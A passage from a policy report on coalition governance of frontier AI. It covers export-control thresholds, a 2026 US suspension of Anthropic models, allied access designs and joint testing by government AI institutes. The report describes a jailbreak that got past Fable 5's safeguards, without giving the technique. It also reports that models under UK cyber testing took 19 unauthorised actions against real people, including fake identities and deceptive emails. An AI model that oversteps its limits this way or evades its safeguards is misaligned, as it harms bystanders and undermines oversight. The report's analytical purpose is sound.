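Wassenaar members only had to raise their threshold for computers as ordinary machines became faster, but a compute threshold for AI needs to move in both directions. It should fall as training becomes more efficient, or it will miss dangerous models. It should also rise as formerly exceptional models become common, or officials will spend their time licensing products that anyone can get. The AI Diffusion Rule adjusted for common models automatically by exempting models weaker than the best open one. It had no mechanism to adjust for more efficient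 training. To give exporters certainty, the drafters specified that the exemption level should not fall as algorithms improved. As a result, the control could loosen automatically but tighten only through a new regulation.

### The intrusion-software entry of 2013

An alternative is to define software by what it can do. Wassenaar's members tried this in December 2013, after reports that European companies had sold spyware to repressive governments. They defined "intrusion software" as software that avoids detection by monitoring tools or defeats a device's protections, and that also extracts data, alters data, or changes how a program runs so that the program carries out outside instructions.

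The drafters controlled the equipment and software that create, deliver, operate or communicate with intrusion software, and the technology for developing it. They did not control intrusion software itself, because that would have made anyone travelling abroad with an infected laptop an exporter.

Security researchers objected that the definition described their daily work. To prove that a flaw is real, a researcher often writes a small program that gets past a protection and runs outside instructions. Explaining the program to the software's maker in another country could count as exporting technology for developing intrusion software. Companies also test their own networks with tools that work like an attacker's. The American draft of May 2015 increased these concerns by proposing to require a licence for every destination except Canada. It drew hundreds of comments, most of them critical.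 Hewlett-Packard dropped its sponsorship of a hacking contest in Japan that year because of uncertainty over the rules.

The United States returned to Vienna to renegotiate, bringing outside specialists including the security researcher Katie Moussouris. In December 2017 members narrowed the entry. They changed the wording about operating and communicating with intrusion software to "command and control", a more specific term for directing an attack. They also exempted technology exchanged to disclose a vulnerability or respond to a cyber incident, and software limited to updates authorised by a system's owner. American controls based on the revised text took effect only in March 2022, more than eight years after the original decision.

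Attack and defence tools were hard to tell apart because they do the same things. The difference is whether the system's owner has agreed to their use, which the code does not show. Wassenaar's drafters usually avoid defining an item by its purpose, but here they could fix a functional definition only by adding exemptions based on purpose.

An entry for models that can "assist in developing biological weapons" would have the same difficulty. The knowledge involved overlaps with vaccine research, and testers have to produce dangerous answers to find out whether a model gives them. Without an exemption, an institute might need a licence to send such results to an allied institute as a warning. A coalition should work with testers to include exemptions for safety testing and incident response in the first draft, rather than add them four years later as Wassenaar did.

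### Compute, measured capability or a list of names

Compute has advantages as a threshold. A developer knows its planned total before training starts, and a cloud company can roughly check it. It also meets Wassenaar's requirement for a clear, objective specification better than most measures of AI. The strongest objection is that compute measures what went into a model, which can become a poor guide to what the model can do, as the halving calculation shows. A developer can also train a small model on a larger one's answers, a technique called distillation. The American entry's counting rule addressed distillation, but only for developers who kept honest records of where their data came from.

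A threshold based on measured capability addresses the danger directly. Officials could test whether a model finds unknown flaws in software, for instance, and require a licence above a certain score. But someone with better prompts or tools may later get much more out of the model than the testers did, and by then copies may be abroad. A developer that wants to avoid a licence also has a reason to test less thoroughly. Results come only after training, so the weights need protection before anyone knows whether they belong on the list. The AI Diffusion Rule's exemption for weaker models was based on capability, but it referred to "an aggregate of widely used benchmarks" without naming any.

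The simplest method is to list models by name, as governments already do with companies on sanctions lists. An exporter can look up a model and know at once whether exporting it requires a licence. But officials can list a model only once they know about it, and its developer may release a successor before a group of states agrees to list it. Somebody also has to decide whether a fine-tuned copy is still the same model. A list of names would also single out particular companies, whose home governments would be tempted to use their veto.

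A combination would deal with the worst of these problems. Officials could use compute to decide which models need secure storage and a test, then use the test results to decide which of those models need a licence. They could then publish the names so that exporters do not have to guess. The early access that officials get under the American executive order of June 2026 is a similar middle step, though it is voluntary and does not lead to a licence. Coalition members could agree on the test in advance and let their institutes apply it, to avoid negotiating over every model.

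### No common entry for weights

No group of states has published a common control-list entry for model weights. Wassenaar's outcome statements up to 2025 mention no such entry, and the controls its members adopted outside it to get around Russia's veto do not cover trained models. The Pax Silica Declaration sets no common control either. The United States wrote the only entry that named weights, and its partners had no vote on it.

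Agreement would probably be hard to reach under Wassenaar's own criteria. The military importance of advanced models is probably the easiest point to establish, and the drafting problem has at least partial solutions. The criterion on foreign availability is more difficult, because a single open-weight release from outside the group can make an equivalent model available worldwide. Wassenaar's lists also generally exempt software and technology in the public domain, so an entry in the usual form would not cover open weights. Members would also have to show that governments can control the export in practice, but most of the evidence is in the developers' own logs.

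A common control-list entry therefore makes sense only for closed models that are well ahead of anything available to download, and only if a group can update it faster than that lead disappears. A Wassenaar proposal takes at least a year to become enforceable law. States that want to act sooner could agree on the security conditions for storing weights. These conditions go out of date more slowly than a threshold, and each government could apply them through its own contracts or licences while the argument over a threshold continues.

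## Who among allies gets access to the most capable models?

No group of allied states has agreed on who may use the most capable AI models. Until June 2026, developers mostly chose their own customers. The US government then intervened, first with an order to one company and later with a review framework that it has not published. Because the leading developers are American, an ally's access now depends on the US government as well as on a contract with the developer.

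### The directive of 12 June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the two share an underlying model, which finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 was available to the general public, with strong safeguards against such uses. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to members of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for organisations that defend computer systems.

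Amazon's researchers soon found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, known as a "jailbreak". On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called the US treasury secretary about it, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reported that at least five other companies also contacted senior officials. Officials spent hours on 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down.

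The formal directive arrived at 5:21 p.m. and took effect immediately. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it barred all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from both models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, including Americans, but kept its older models available.

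The directive was an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties and relied on a 2018 law covering emerging technologies, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). An export-control expert said the department had never used this power before. Other experts questioned whether it covered these models, because customers use them over a network and American export rules do not control remote access.

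In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Members of Congress, 2026), two Democrats and two Republicans in the House of Representatives asked for the legal basis, the evidence and the criteria for restoring access. The legal technology company Legion sued the government over its Canadian teams' loss of access, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026).

The government restored access in two steps. On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic could provide Mythos 5 without a licence to the organisations listed in an annex to his letter, and to the foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time" (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). The list included more than 100 companies and institutions (Fatimah, *US allows partial release of Anthropic's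 Mythos AI model*, 2026), but the administration did not explain how it had vetted them.

On 30 June, 18 days after the directive, the department lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day, but Mythos 5 was still available only to a set of American organisations while Anthropic and the government discussed whether to readmit other Glasswing members, including foreign ones.

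Anthropic also promised the US government early access to important new models and their safeguards, quick warnings about serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. None of these commitments gives allied governments anything directly.

### What is known about the motive

The government's stated reason, given in Lutnick's letter, was a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models. Anthropic confirms that Amazon's report reached the government before the directive. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks, according to S&P Global (2026). He would neither confirm nor deny that Jassy had called.

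The seriousness of the jailbreak is disputed. Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic says that less capable models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but it also reports that researchers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested its old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Kessler said the Commerce Department assesses models at that same centre. The two accounts are hard to reconcile unless officials thought that even very strong safeguards were not enough for a model this capable.

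The two sides also disagree about whether Anthropic cooperated. David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, said the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused, according to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026). Anthropic says it received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it.

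A separate dispute concerned SK Telecom, South Korea's largest mobile carrier, which was among roughly 150 organisations that joined Glasswing in early June. Days before the directive, the White House ordered Anthropic to revoke the carrier's access over alleged ties to China, according to a Wired report summarised in Tom's Hardware's *SK Telecom named as the Korean carrier*. SK Telecom denied such ties, according to gentic.news (2026). A source told The Washington Post that Anthropic had revoked the access as soon as the problem came to light, but the paper also reported that the case had damaged the administration's trust in Anthropic, according to The Asia Business Daily's *U.S. Blocks Foreign Access to Mythos*.

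Michael Froman, president of the Council on Foreign Relations, adds a third possible motive, the government's older quarrel with Anthropic over limits on military use of its models. His *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* concludes that the decisive reason may never be known. The evidence is strongest for the jailbreak as the immediate trigger, because the calls and the directive came within about a day of each other. The SK Telecom case and the older quarrel probably made officials less patient, but the evidence for this is thinner. The motive affects what allies could do to prevent another ban. An allied government could screen its own companies for Chinese ties, but it could not repair an American model's safeguards or settle a quarrel between Washington and a developer.

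### The trusted-partners idea at Évian

Four days after the directive, G7 leaders meeting in Évian discussed giving a limited number of "trusted partners" access to the leading American models, which would exempt them from the ban on foreign nationals. Several delegates raised the idea with American officials, mainly Lutnick, around the opening dinner, according to Reuters' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026). Reuters does not say who first proposed it. The term "trusted partners" had already appeared in the American executive order of 2 June.

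One diplomatic source said the partners could be countries or companies. If France were the partner, its government could presumably help decide which French banks and agencies used the model. But if a French bank were the partner, it would deal directly with the developer and the US government, and the French government might have no say.

G7 countries would use the models mainly to strengthen their cyber defences against rivals such as China, according to The National. No European bank had access to Mythos at the time, although experts feared that attackers with such a model could break into banks' systems. The EU wanted access partly to study what the model meant for security. European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen argued that sharing was in both sides' interest because American and European financial systems are interconnected.

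No public agreement followed. One source had told Reuters not to expect a statement at the summit. On 1 July a Commission spokesman said the EU was still seeking access to Mythos through Glasswing and had OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber in the meantime, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice*. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reported that Lutnick's letter of 26 June allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5, but these were American organisations. The EU and several European governments had signed the Pax Silica Declaration that same week but did not get Mythos in return.

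### From the developers' lists to the government's

Before the directive, developers granted access to the most capable cyber models through their own programmes. In April 2026 Anthropic gave an earlier Mythos model to a few dozen cybersecurity vendors and technology companies, and to the US government. In June it planned to add about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. OpenAI ran a similar programme, Daybreak, for its cyber model.

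A foreign company could join without an agreement between its government and Washington. This let the programmes expand quickly, but a developer has no intelligence service to investigate an applicant's ties. Several weeks before the directive, Anthropic did give the administration a list of 111 organisations with early access, according to Kim (2026), in *South Korean Telecom Firm Suspected of Ties to China*.

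Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June, gave the government a formal part in this process. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs officials to develop a classified test of models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides whether a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers can then give federal agencies up to 30 days with a covered model before they release it to "other trusted partners", and can work with the government to choose those partners. The release to partners may come well before the public launch.

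In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a Democratic-leaning research organisation, argues that the June directive starkly contradicts the order's clause against mandatory licensing. Strictly, it does not, because the clause limits what the order itself authorises, and the Commerce Department acted under an older law ten days later. But Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the order's pathway, so a company that declines to take part has to consider that threat.

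In late June, OpenAI also limited a release at the government's request. It launched GPT-5.6 as a preview for a small group of partners and told officials who the partners were. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, accepted the need for safety testing but objected to "the government picking the customers", as Fatimah reported. The administration cleared a broad launch in July.

Later that month CNBC reported that Glasswing and Daybreak would need government approval for their partner lists. CNBC's source said the decisions would go through Gold Eagle, a new federal clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*. A White House official denied that the government approves releases, and Benzinga's *Trump Administration Seeks Control* quotes an official as saying that decisions on timing and scope "rest entirely with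 the companies". Both accounts could be technically true, since a developer may submit its list voluntarily but still be afraid to ignore an objection.

Officials presented the framework to leading AI companies on 4 August and decided not to publish it. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it covers closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but defines neither term clearly. During the review, developers would keep the model in a high-security environment, log who uses it and limit their own employees' access. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that smaller developers fear customers will prefer models with apparent government approval.

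The framework excludes open-weight models, so a foreign organisation that cannot get an American model may still be able to download a strong alternative. In July the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which matched or beat Fable and GPT-5.6 on at least one independent benchmark. This result does not show that Kimi K3 is as good at cyber defence, but it makes refusing allies access look less effective at keeping such capabilities scarce.

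### What foreign governments still do not know

The executive order neither lists foreign governments as possible trusted partners nor rules them out. In August, people who had attended the White House briefings did not know whether any foreign government would qualify. According to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), it was still unclear in October whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

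An allied government therefore cannot tell whether developers may let its institute test a model while US agencies are reviewing it, or whether those agencies may share their findings. The order makes federal access subject to confidentiality and nondisclosure requirements. These protect developers' secrets, but depending on how officials wrote them, they could also stop one government from warning another.

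Secrecy makes a refusal harder to challenge. If a developer turns down a German agency, the agency may not know whether the company made a commercial decision or followed an official request. It would not know whom to lobby or what to change to qualify. The United States has reasons to keep its cyber tests classified, since a published test could reveal which weaknesses worry it most, but those reasons do not apply to the eligibility rules for allies.

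### The dispute over British testing

Access for evaluation became a separate dispute in September 2026. Britain's AI Security Institute tests models for dangerous capabilities, and leading developers have voluntarily let it do so before release. On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) attributes the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director.

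A senior American official said the aim was to secure American systems before partners received the models, and called this "our policy with every new frontier model". If so, the policy was recent or officials had applied it unevenly. Anthropic says the British institute helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before its June launch. In July, when few organisations outside the United States could use Mythos 5, the institute tested that model too.

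*OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that Anthropic had already withheld its newer Mythos 5.1 from the institute, the second time in a month that the company had not submitted a model. Anthropic announced that it was limiting Mythos 5.1 to a set of American organisations and working with the government to add partners in other countries.

The request that Britain wait could have the same effect as refusing it access before release. If US agencies use their full 30 days and the developer launches on the thirty-first, the British institute would have no time to test the model before release. To avoid this, the developer would have to delay its launch or let the two institutes work in parallel. Letting British testers start on the same day as American ones would not make American systems less secure unless the testers leaked the model or its findings.

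On 11 October The Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed its decision. Developers could again give the institute early access without coming into conflict with the administration, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The White House, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately comment. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, reported that the reversal also covered Google DeepMind's unreleased models and followed private lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan.

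Britain got its access back within about three weeks of the Politico report, but not through any procedure another country could follow. No published agreement specifies when Washington may ask for another delay. Bloomberg has described the British institute as the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world, and Britain is one of the closest American allies. A smaller institute in a less influential country would probably have found it harder to get the decision changed.

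### Three designs for a shared rule

A coalition could replace these informal decisions with an agreed rule. It could admit whole countries, approve individual organisations or give access only to government testers. The table lists terms each design would need.

| Design | Vetting | Security | Revocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country tiers | The country's export law, enforcement and record on diversion | Developers check where customers are based and prevent resale | Published grounds and a notice period, with faster suspension in an emergency |
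| Cleared organisations | Each organisation's owners, foreign ties, staff and purpose | Named accounts, usage logs and incident reports | One organisation at a time, with reasons given to its government |
| Testing only | Each institute and the staff who handle the model | Isolated networks, logs and confidentiality rules | A pause after a breach, until the institute has fixed the cause |

Country tiers are the most predictable option. A hospital in an approved country would qualify without asking Washington for permission, and its government would know what it had to do to keep that status. But a tier list can divide close allies, as the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 did when it placed allies, including EU members, in different tiers.

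A country's status is also a poor guide to individual customers. South Korea was in the top tier of the 2025 rule and helped found Pax Silica, yet American officials objected to SK Telecom, its largest mobile carrier. A tier system would have given SK Telecom access whether or not the suspicions were justified. A tier system for models like Mythos would therefore need a way to exclude a company without downgrading its country. It would also have to specify whether a customer's headquarters, location or nationality counts. In June, foreign engineers working in American offices lost access solely because of their nationality.

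Clearing individual organisations addresses this problem directly. Lutnick's annex of 26 June took this approach and covered the listed organisations' foreign employees, so a multinational company did not have to split its security team by nationality. If one listed organisation becomes a concern, the government can remove it without affecting the others.

The disadvantages are delay and favouritism. Somebody has to investigate each applicant, and a large bank can handle the paperwork more easily than a regional hospital. Conner warns that an administration could secretly favour political allies or companies in which the president's family has invested. Allied governments could reduce both risks by doing much of the vetting themselves. A host government would nominate organisations and check their ownership, and the United States would have a fixed period, perhaps 30 days, to object and explain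 why. These checks would also give Washington information it may lack about foreign companies.

Testing-only access involves the fewest people. An institute would examine the model and tell its government what attackers might do with it, without giving the model to banks or ministries. The developer's commercial position would hardly change. Such access might still carry serious risks, because testers often work with the model's safeguards turned off.

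The British institute's tests in July show why the security terms matter. Nolan reports that during cybersecurity evaluations, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, including creating fake identities and sending deceptive emails. The institute had deliberately given the models internet access and turned off key safety filters. It is now building new network controls and real-time monitoring. A shared rule should require that such controls be in place before testing starts and that incidents be reported to the developer and both governments.

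Testing access is probably the easiest of the three to agree on, and a coalition could guarantee it to every member institute that meets the security terms. It would not satisfy allies that want to defend their own networks, because an institute can warn a bank about a model's abilities but cannot scan all of the bank's software. For network defence, clearing organisations one by one seems better than tiers, at least for the few models that officials consider too dangerous for general release. Country status could still help speed up the checks. Individual clearance would be impractical for models like Fable 5, which millions of people use, so a country-based rule or no restriction makes more sense for them.

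### Discretion or predictability

The United States has a reasonable case for keeping some discretion. The directive came only three days after Fable 5's release, and if the danger had been as great as the government feared, consulting a dozen allies first could have delayed action until it was too late. Officials may also suspect a customer because of secret intelligence that they cannot cite in a public decision. If that customer is passing answers to a hostile service, giving notice allows time to collect more.

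These arguments support quick action, but they don't justify leaving allies to guess what the rules are. Companies outside the United States have to choose between American models they could lose at any time and open models, largely Chinese, that Froman describes as a step behind and riskier in other ways. A bank that builds its defences around Mythos needs some assurance that it will still have the model during an attack. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, told Axios that partners should help set common standards "rather than having something that gets imposed".

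The next suspension could be harder on foreigners than the one in June. Because Anthropic could not separate foreign users from Americans, American companies lost access too. Within two days, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts had asked the government to lift the restrictions. HSF Kramer notes that Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to let it collect data on citizenship and nationality. If developers can check nationality reliably, the government could cut off only foreigners and would probably face less pressure at home to restore their access.

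A coalition could keep the emergency power but limit it. The supplier could suspend a model immediately but would have to give allied governments its reasons in confidence within a few days. The suspension would lapse after two weeks unless the supplier renewed it in writing. Institutes and cleared defenders would keep their access unless they were the source of the danger. These limits would have made some difference in June, when American organisations waited two weeks for Mythos 5 and foreign ones waited longer.

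Members would also need to agree on what justifies a suspension. Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners to draft a scale for rating jailbreaks. It would score how far a technique takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it needs and how easily others can find it. Developers should not set the scores alone, since they want to keep selling the model. Allied institutes could apply the same scale, and a low score would make it harder to justify cutting off an entire country.

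The US government may see no reason to accept such limits while American companies are ahead. President Trump told Axios that the United States was "leading everybody by a lot". The government would give up some freedom by making a promise to allies and would gain no new model, but it could get better information. South Korea's government is better placed than Anthropic to investigate SK Telecom's ties to China, and would have more reason to share what it found if a warning about one company did not put every other Korean user's access at risk.

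## How do coalitions turn shared testing into technical standards?

Once government institutes have access to a model, several of them can run the same test, work out why their results differ, agree on a method and publish it. A formal standards body or a national regulator can then adopt that method. The main network of AI testing institutes published its first guide to methods in July 2026.

### Measurement, management and acceptable risk

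A measurement standard specifies how to test something. For example, a standard for testing whether an AI agent (a model that plans and uses software tools to carry out tasks) leaks personal data might specify which tasks to use, how many attempts to allow and how to score the results. Experts can settle most of these choices themselves, because they can run two rival methods on the same model and see which gives more consistent results.

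A management standard sets out the procedures a company should have, such as who approves a release and how staff report incidents. Experts can describe good practice, but experiments are less useful for choosing between procedures. The choice also affects competition, since a large developer can handle more paperwork than a small one.

A standard for acceptable risk sets a limit, for example that an agent may leak data in no more than one task in a thousand. A test can show whether a model meets that limit, but not whether the limit is right. Setting it is a political choice because it depends on who would suffer from the leaks and what people would lose if the product stayed off the market. Governments differ on this. The 35 countries behind the AI Opportunity Statement, for instance, favour "pro-growth" regulation and promise nothing on safety testing.

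Measurement also involves some value judgements. An agent may plan something harmful and then fail to do it because a tool breaks. Testers have to decide whether that run counts as safe, and two competent teams could disagree without either making a technical mistake.

### What the institutes tested together

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation founded it in November 2024, according to NIST's *International Consensus and Open Questions on Best Practices for Automated AI Evaluations*. Its members have run three joint testing exercises.

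In November 2024, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, as it then called itself, ran a pilot test on a single model. It used two software platforms, Moonshot and Inspect, and recorded settings such as maximum answer length. Members could then discuss how differences in method had affected the results. The next exercise compared safeguards across languages. Its report, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), has separate chapters on nine languages, from Cantonese to Telugu.

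The third and largest exercise tested agents. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes its two parts. Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led those on cybersecurity.

The institutes assembled about 1,500 tasks and 1,200 tools for the Singapore-led part, according to *International joint testing exercise*, a summary from the UK's AI Security Institute. One open-weight and one closed model acted as agents. Two other models judged whether the agents had behaved safely, and human reviewers then checked the verdicts in nine languages: English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu.

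Even in their best languages, neither agent did well, with one passing about 57% of the safety tests and the other about 35%. In the earlier exercise, which involved only conversation, the best rates reached about 99%. The two exercises used different models and topics, so the gap is only weak evidence that models are less safe when they act than when they talk. Safeguards were slightly stronger in English overall, with a pass rate of about 40%, but for some combinations of model and risk they were no stronger than in other languages, or were weaker.

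### Why the results disagreed

The automated judges often disagreed with the human reviewers. One judge differed from them in about 23% of cases and the other in about 28%. For a simple pass-or-fail verdict, the disagreement rate sets a limit on how far the judge's overall pass rate can be from the human one:

|judge's pass rate − human pass rate| ≤ disagreement rate

If people passed 40% of an agent's runs, a judge that disagreed with them 23% of the time could report a pass rate anywhere from 17% to 63%. Mistakes in opposite directions would partly cancel out, but in most languages the judges were more lenient than people, so a regulator that relied on them would tend to overestimate how safe agents are. The true disagreement rate may also be higher, because the human reviewers could see the judges' verdicts, which may have influenced some of them.

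*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) reports that automated judging was least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. A standard that allowed automated judges everywhere would therefore work worst for speakers of those languages. Requiring human reviewers would solve much of this problem but raise the cost of every test.

The cybersecurity part examined the test settings. Institutes from Britain, Australia and the EU ran two open models on two public sets of hacking tasks. They all started from the same configuration, with ten attempts at each task and a limit of 2.5 million tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) per attempt. Each institute then varied some settings.

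One model became less accurate as the testers raised its temperature, a setting that makes answers more random, while the other hardly changed. Doubling the token limit produced almost no additional successes. Faults in the virtual machines affected 13% to 40% of the tasks that the models failed. These tasks were still solvable, but the faults may have caused some of the failures. Reporting only the final score would have hidden these faults, and an institute with better-maintained machines might have rated the same model as more dangerous.

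These findings are useful for a measurement standard because they suggest that testers should tune some settings for each model, publish those settings, and read the records of failed attempts before concluding that a model lacks an ability. They don't suggest what score should stop a release. UK AISI also cautions that the cybersecurity part covered few models and had limited statistical power.

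Outsiders cannot fully check the results because the institutes identified the models only by letters. Anonymity probably made cooperation easier, since no government had to publish bad news about a developer from its own country. But it conflicts with the network's view that others should be able to repeat an evaluation.

### Who does the testing

Joint testing does not give every member the same influence. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* found that the lead institutes ran the evaluation and built the analysis tools in all three exercises. Australia also ran independent tests in the two later exercises. Kenya wrote new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, which brought regional risks into the test. But of the four non-lead institutes with a substantial part in the design, only Kenya's did not run the models.

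An institute that only translates tasks and reviews answers has to trust another country's computers and code. It can judge whether a Kiswahili answer is harmful, but it may not be able to repeat the whole test when a new model comes out. Letting each member run at least a small part of every exercise would cost more and take longer, but more governments could then use the resulting method on their own.

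The United States founded the network and is still a member, but the reports on the two later exercises do not list it among the participants. It has had more influence through its own national guidance. In early 2026 NIST asked for public comments on NIST AI 800-2, a draft on automated benchmark tests of language models, and the network then built its guide on that document.

### From a joint test to a published method

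After meeting in San Diego in 2025, members published the principles they agreed on. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* recommends that evaluators decide what they want to find out before they start, explain their methods so that others can repeat the work, report how uncertain the results are, and consider different languages and cultures.

Members left other questions open, including how flexible a report template should be, how to test a whole AI system instead of only the model inside it, and how much to publish. Detailed results help other testers, but they can also help people misuse the model. Members also disagreed about whether each evaluation needs a risk model, an account of how the ability under test could lead to real harm.

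The network, abbreviated NAAIMES, completed its first best-practice guide in time for its July 2026 meeting in Seoul. The guide is for third-party evaluators, which are organisations that test models they did not develop (NAAIMES, 2026). It covers the steps of an evaluation in order, from choosing an objective and a benchmark to keeping logs and fixing faults. It also covers capability elicitation, which means getting a model to perform as well as it can so that a poor prompt does not make a dangerous model look harmless.

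Some members have since given their own answers to the open questions. Canada's institute recommends disclosing as much as possible but withholding sensitive material, such as test data on chemical or biological weapons, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). France's institute advises evaluators who are short of time or money to first ask which decision the test should inform. Members plan further guidance, particularly on agents.

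The guide took 20 months from the network's founding and deals almost entirely with measurement. Evaluators can choose whether to follow it, but a regulator could make it compulsory by citing it in national law, and a buyer could write it into a contract. Formal standards bodies offer a slower route that reaches more countries.

### The formal route through ISO, IEC and the European bodies

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) are private organisations whose members are national standards bodies and committees. Their joint subcommittee on AI, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, had 39 participating and 26 observing members in August 2024, according to *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024). The subcommittee had published 31 standards and was working on another 35, on subjects including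 terminology, risk management and the robustness of neural networks.

Experts draft a text in a working group, and national bodies then vote on it, with one vote per country. A draft passes if at least two-thirds of the participating members that vote approve it and no more than a quarter of all votes are negative. If only the 39 participating members voted and none abstained, ten objections would stop a draft. No country has a veto like the one Russia uses in the Wassenaar Arrangement.

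ISO normally allows 18 to 36 months to develop a new standard and usually reviews it every five years, although a committee can start a review sooner. A standard published in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, would not be due for its normal review until late 2027. ISO also has a fast-track procedure that lets a member submit an existing document directly for a vote. A national body could submit the network's guide this way, which would save most of the drafting time, but it would still have to persuade countries that had no part in writing the guide.

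The subcommittee has a broader membership than the network, but members mostly send standards specialists with less technical knowledge of AI than the institutes have. Many depend on advice from companies, which have an interest in the result. Government institutes could advise their national bodies instead. ISO and IEC sell most of their standards, so a small company or university may have to pay to read a rule that affects it.

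In Europe, the standards organisations CEN and CENELEC have a joint committee on AI. National bodies vote on its standards, and bigger countries' votes carry more weight. In 2023 the European Commission asked for standards to support the EU's AI Act by April 2025, but the committee missed that deadline. Its first draft written specifically for the Act, on quality management, went out for public comment in October 2025.

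The European committee has adopted some SC 42 texts, including one on terminology. It wrote its own quality management standard because the international one, ISO/IEC 42001, mainly helps an organisation manage risks to its own objectives, whereas the AI Act protects people's health, safety and fundamental rights. Even a management standard can therefore depend on a political choice about whose risks to manage.

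The standards are voluntary, but the AI Act is binding. If the Commission accepts a standard and publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, authorities must presume that a company following it meets the legal requirements it covers. A company can use another method if it shows that the method is good enough. Most of the standards work concerns high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring. For the most capable general-purpose models, the EU has so far relied on a code of practice instead.

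### Three possible memberships

*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* compares three groups that might write safety standards for the most advanced models. The smallest is the EU and the countries that signed the Seoul Declaration at an AI summit in May 2024. Another is the United States, China and perhaps the other Seoul signatories. The largest is all of SC 42. The table shows the paper's ratings of the three groups.

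| Membership | Speed of response | Legitimacy | Expertise | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten Seoul signatories and the EU | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds; methods of testing |
| United States and China, perhaps with the other signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents |
| All of SC 42 | Low | High | Low | Terminology; making systems work together |

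The ratings are judgements made before the network had done much work, and its record since then only modestly supports the high rating for speed. The network took twenty months to produce one guide, which is within ISO's normal range for a full standard, although it also ran three joint tests in that time and had to develop its working methods from scratch. A small group could probably revise the guide much faster than ISO revises a standard, which may be a greater advantage than producing the first version quickly.

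Low legitimacy is most damaging for safety thresholds, the task to which like-minded countries are best suited, according to the proposal. These countries can probably agree on a limit sooner, but a developer in Brazil or India would have to meet it to sell to them, even though its government had no say. Measurement methods cause less trouble because outsiders can adopt them and still set their own limits.

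The option that includes China has become harder to arrange. American and Chinese officials would have to negotiate directly, and the proposal identified American suspicion of China's role in standards bodies as the main obstacle. Since then, the two governments have set up competing groups, Pax Silica and WAICO. Incident response may still be the best place to start, since each country would benefit from a warning about a failure that could spread to its own systems.

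The three groups could also work in sequence. The small group would develop and test a method, then submit it to SC 42 for wider approval. This would let the institutes update their guide while the formal version moved more slowly. Regulators would need to know which version applied, since the two would soon differ.

### The Hiroshima code and its reports

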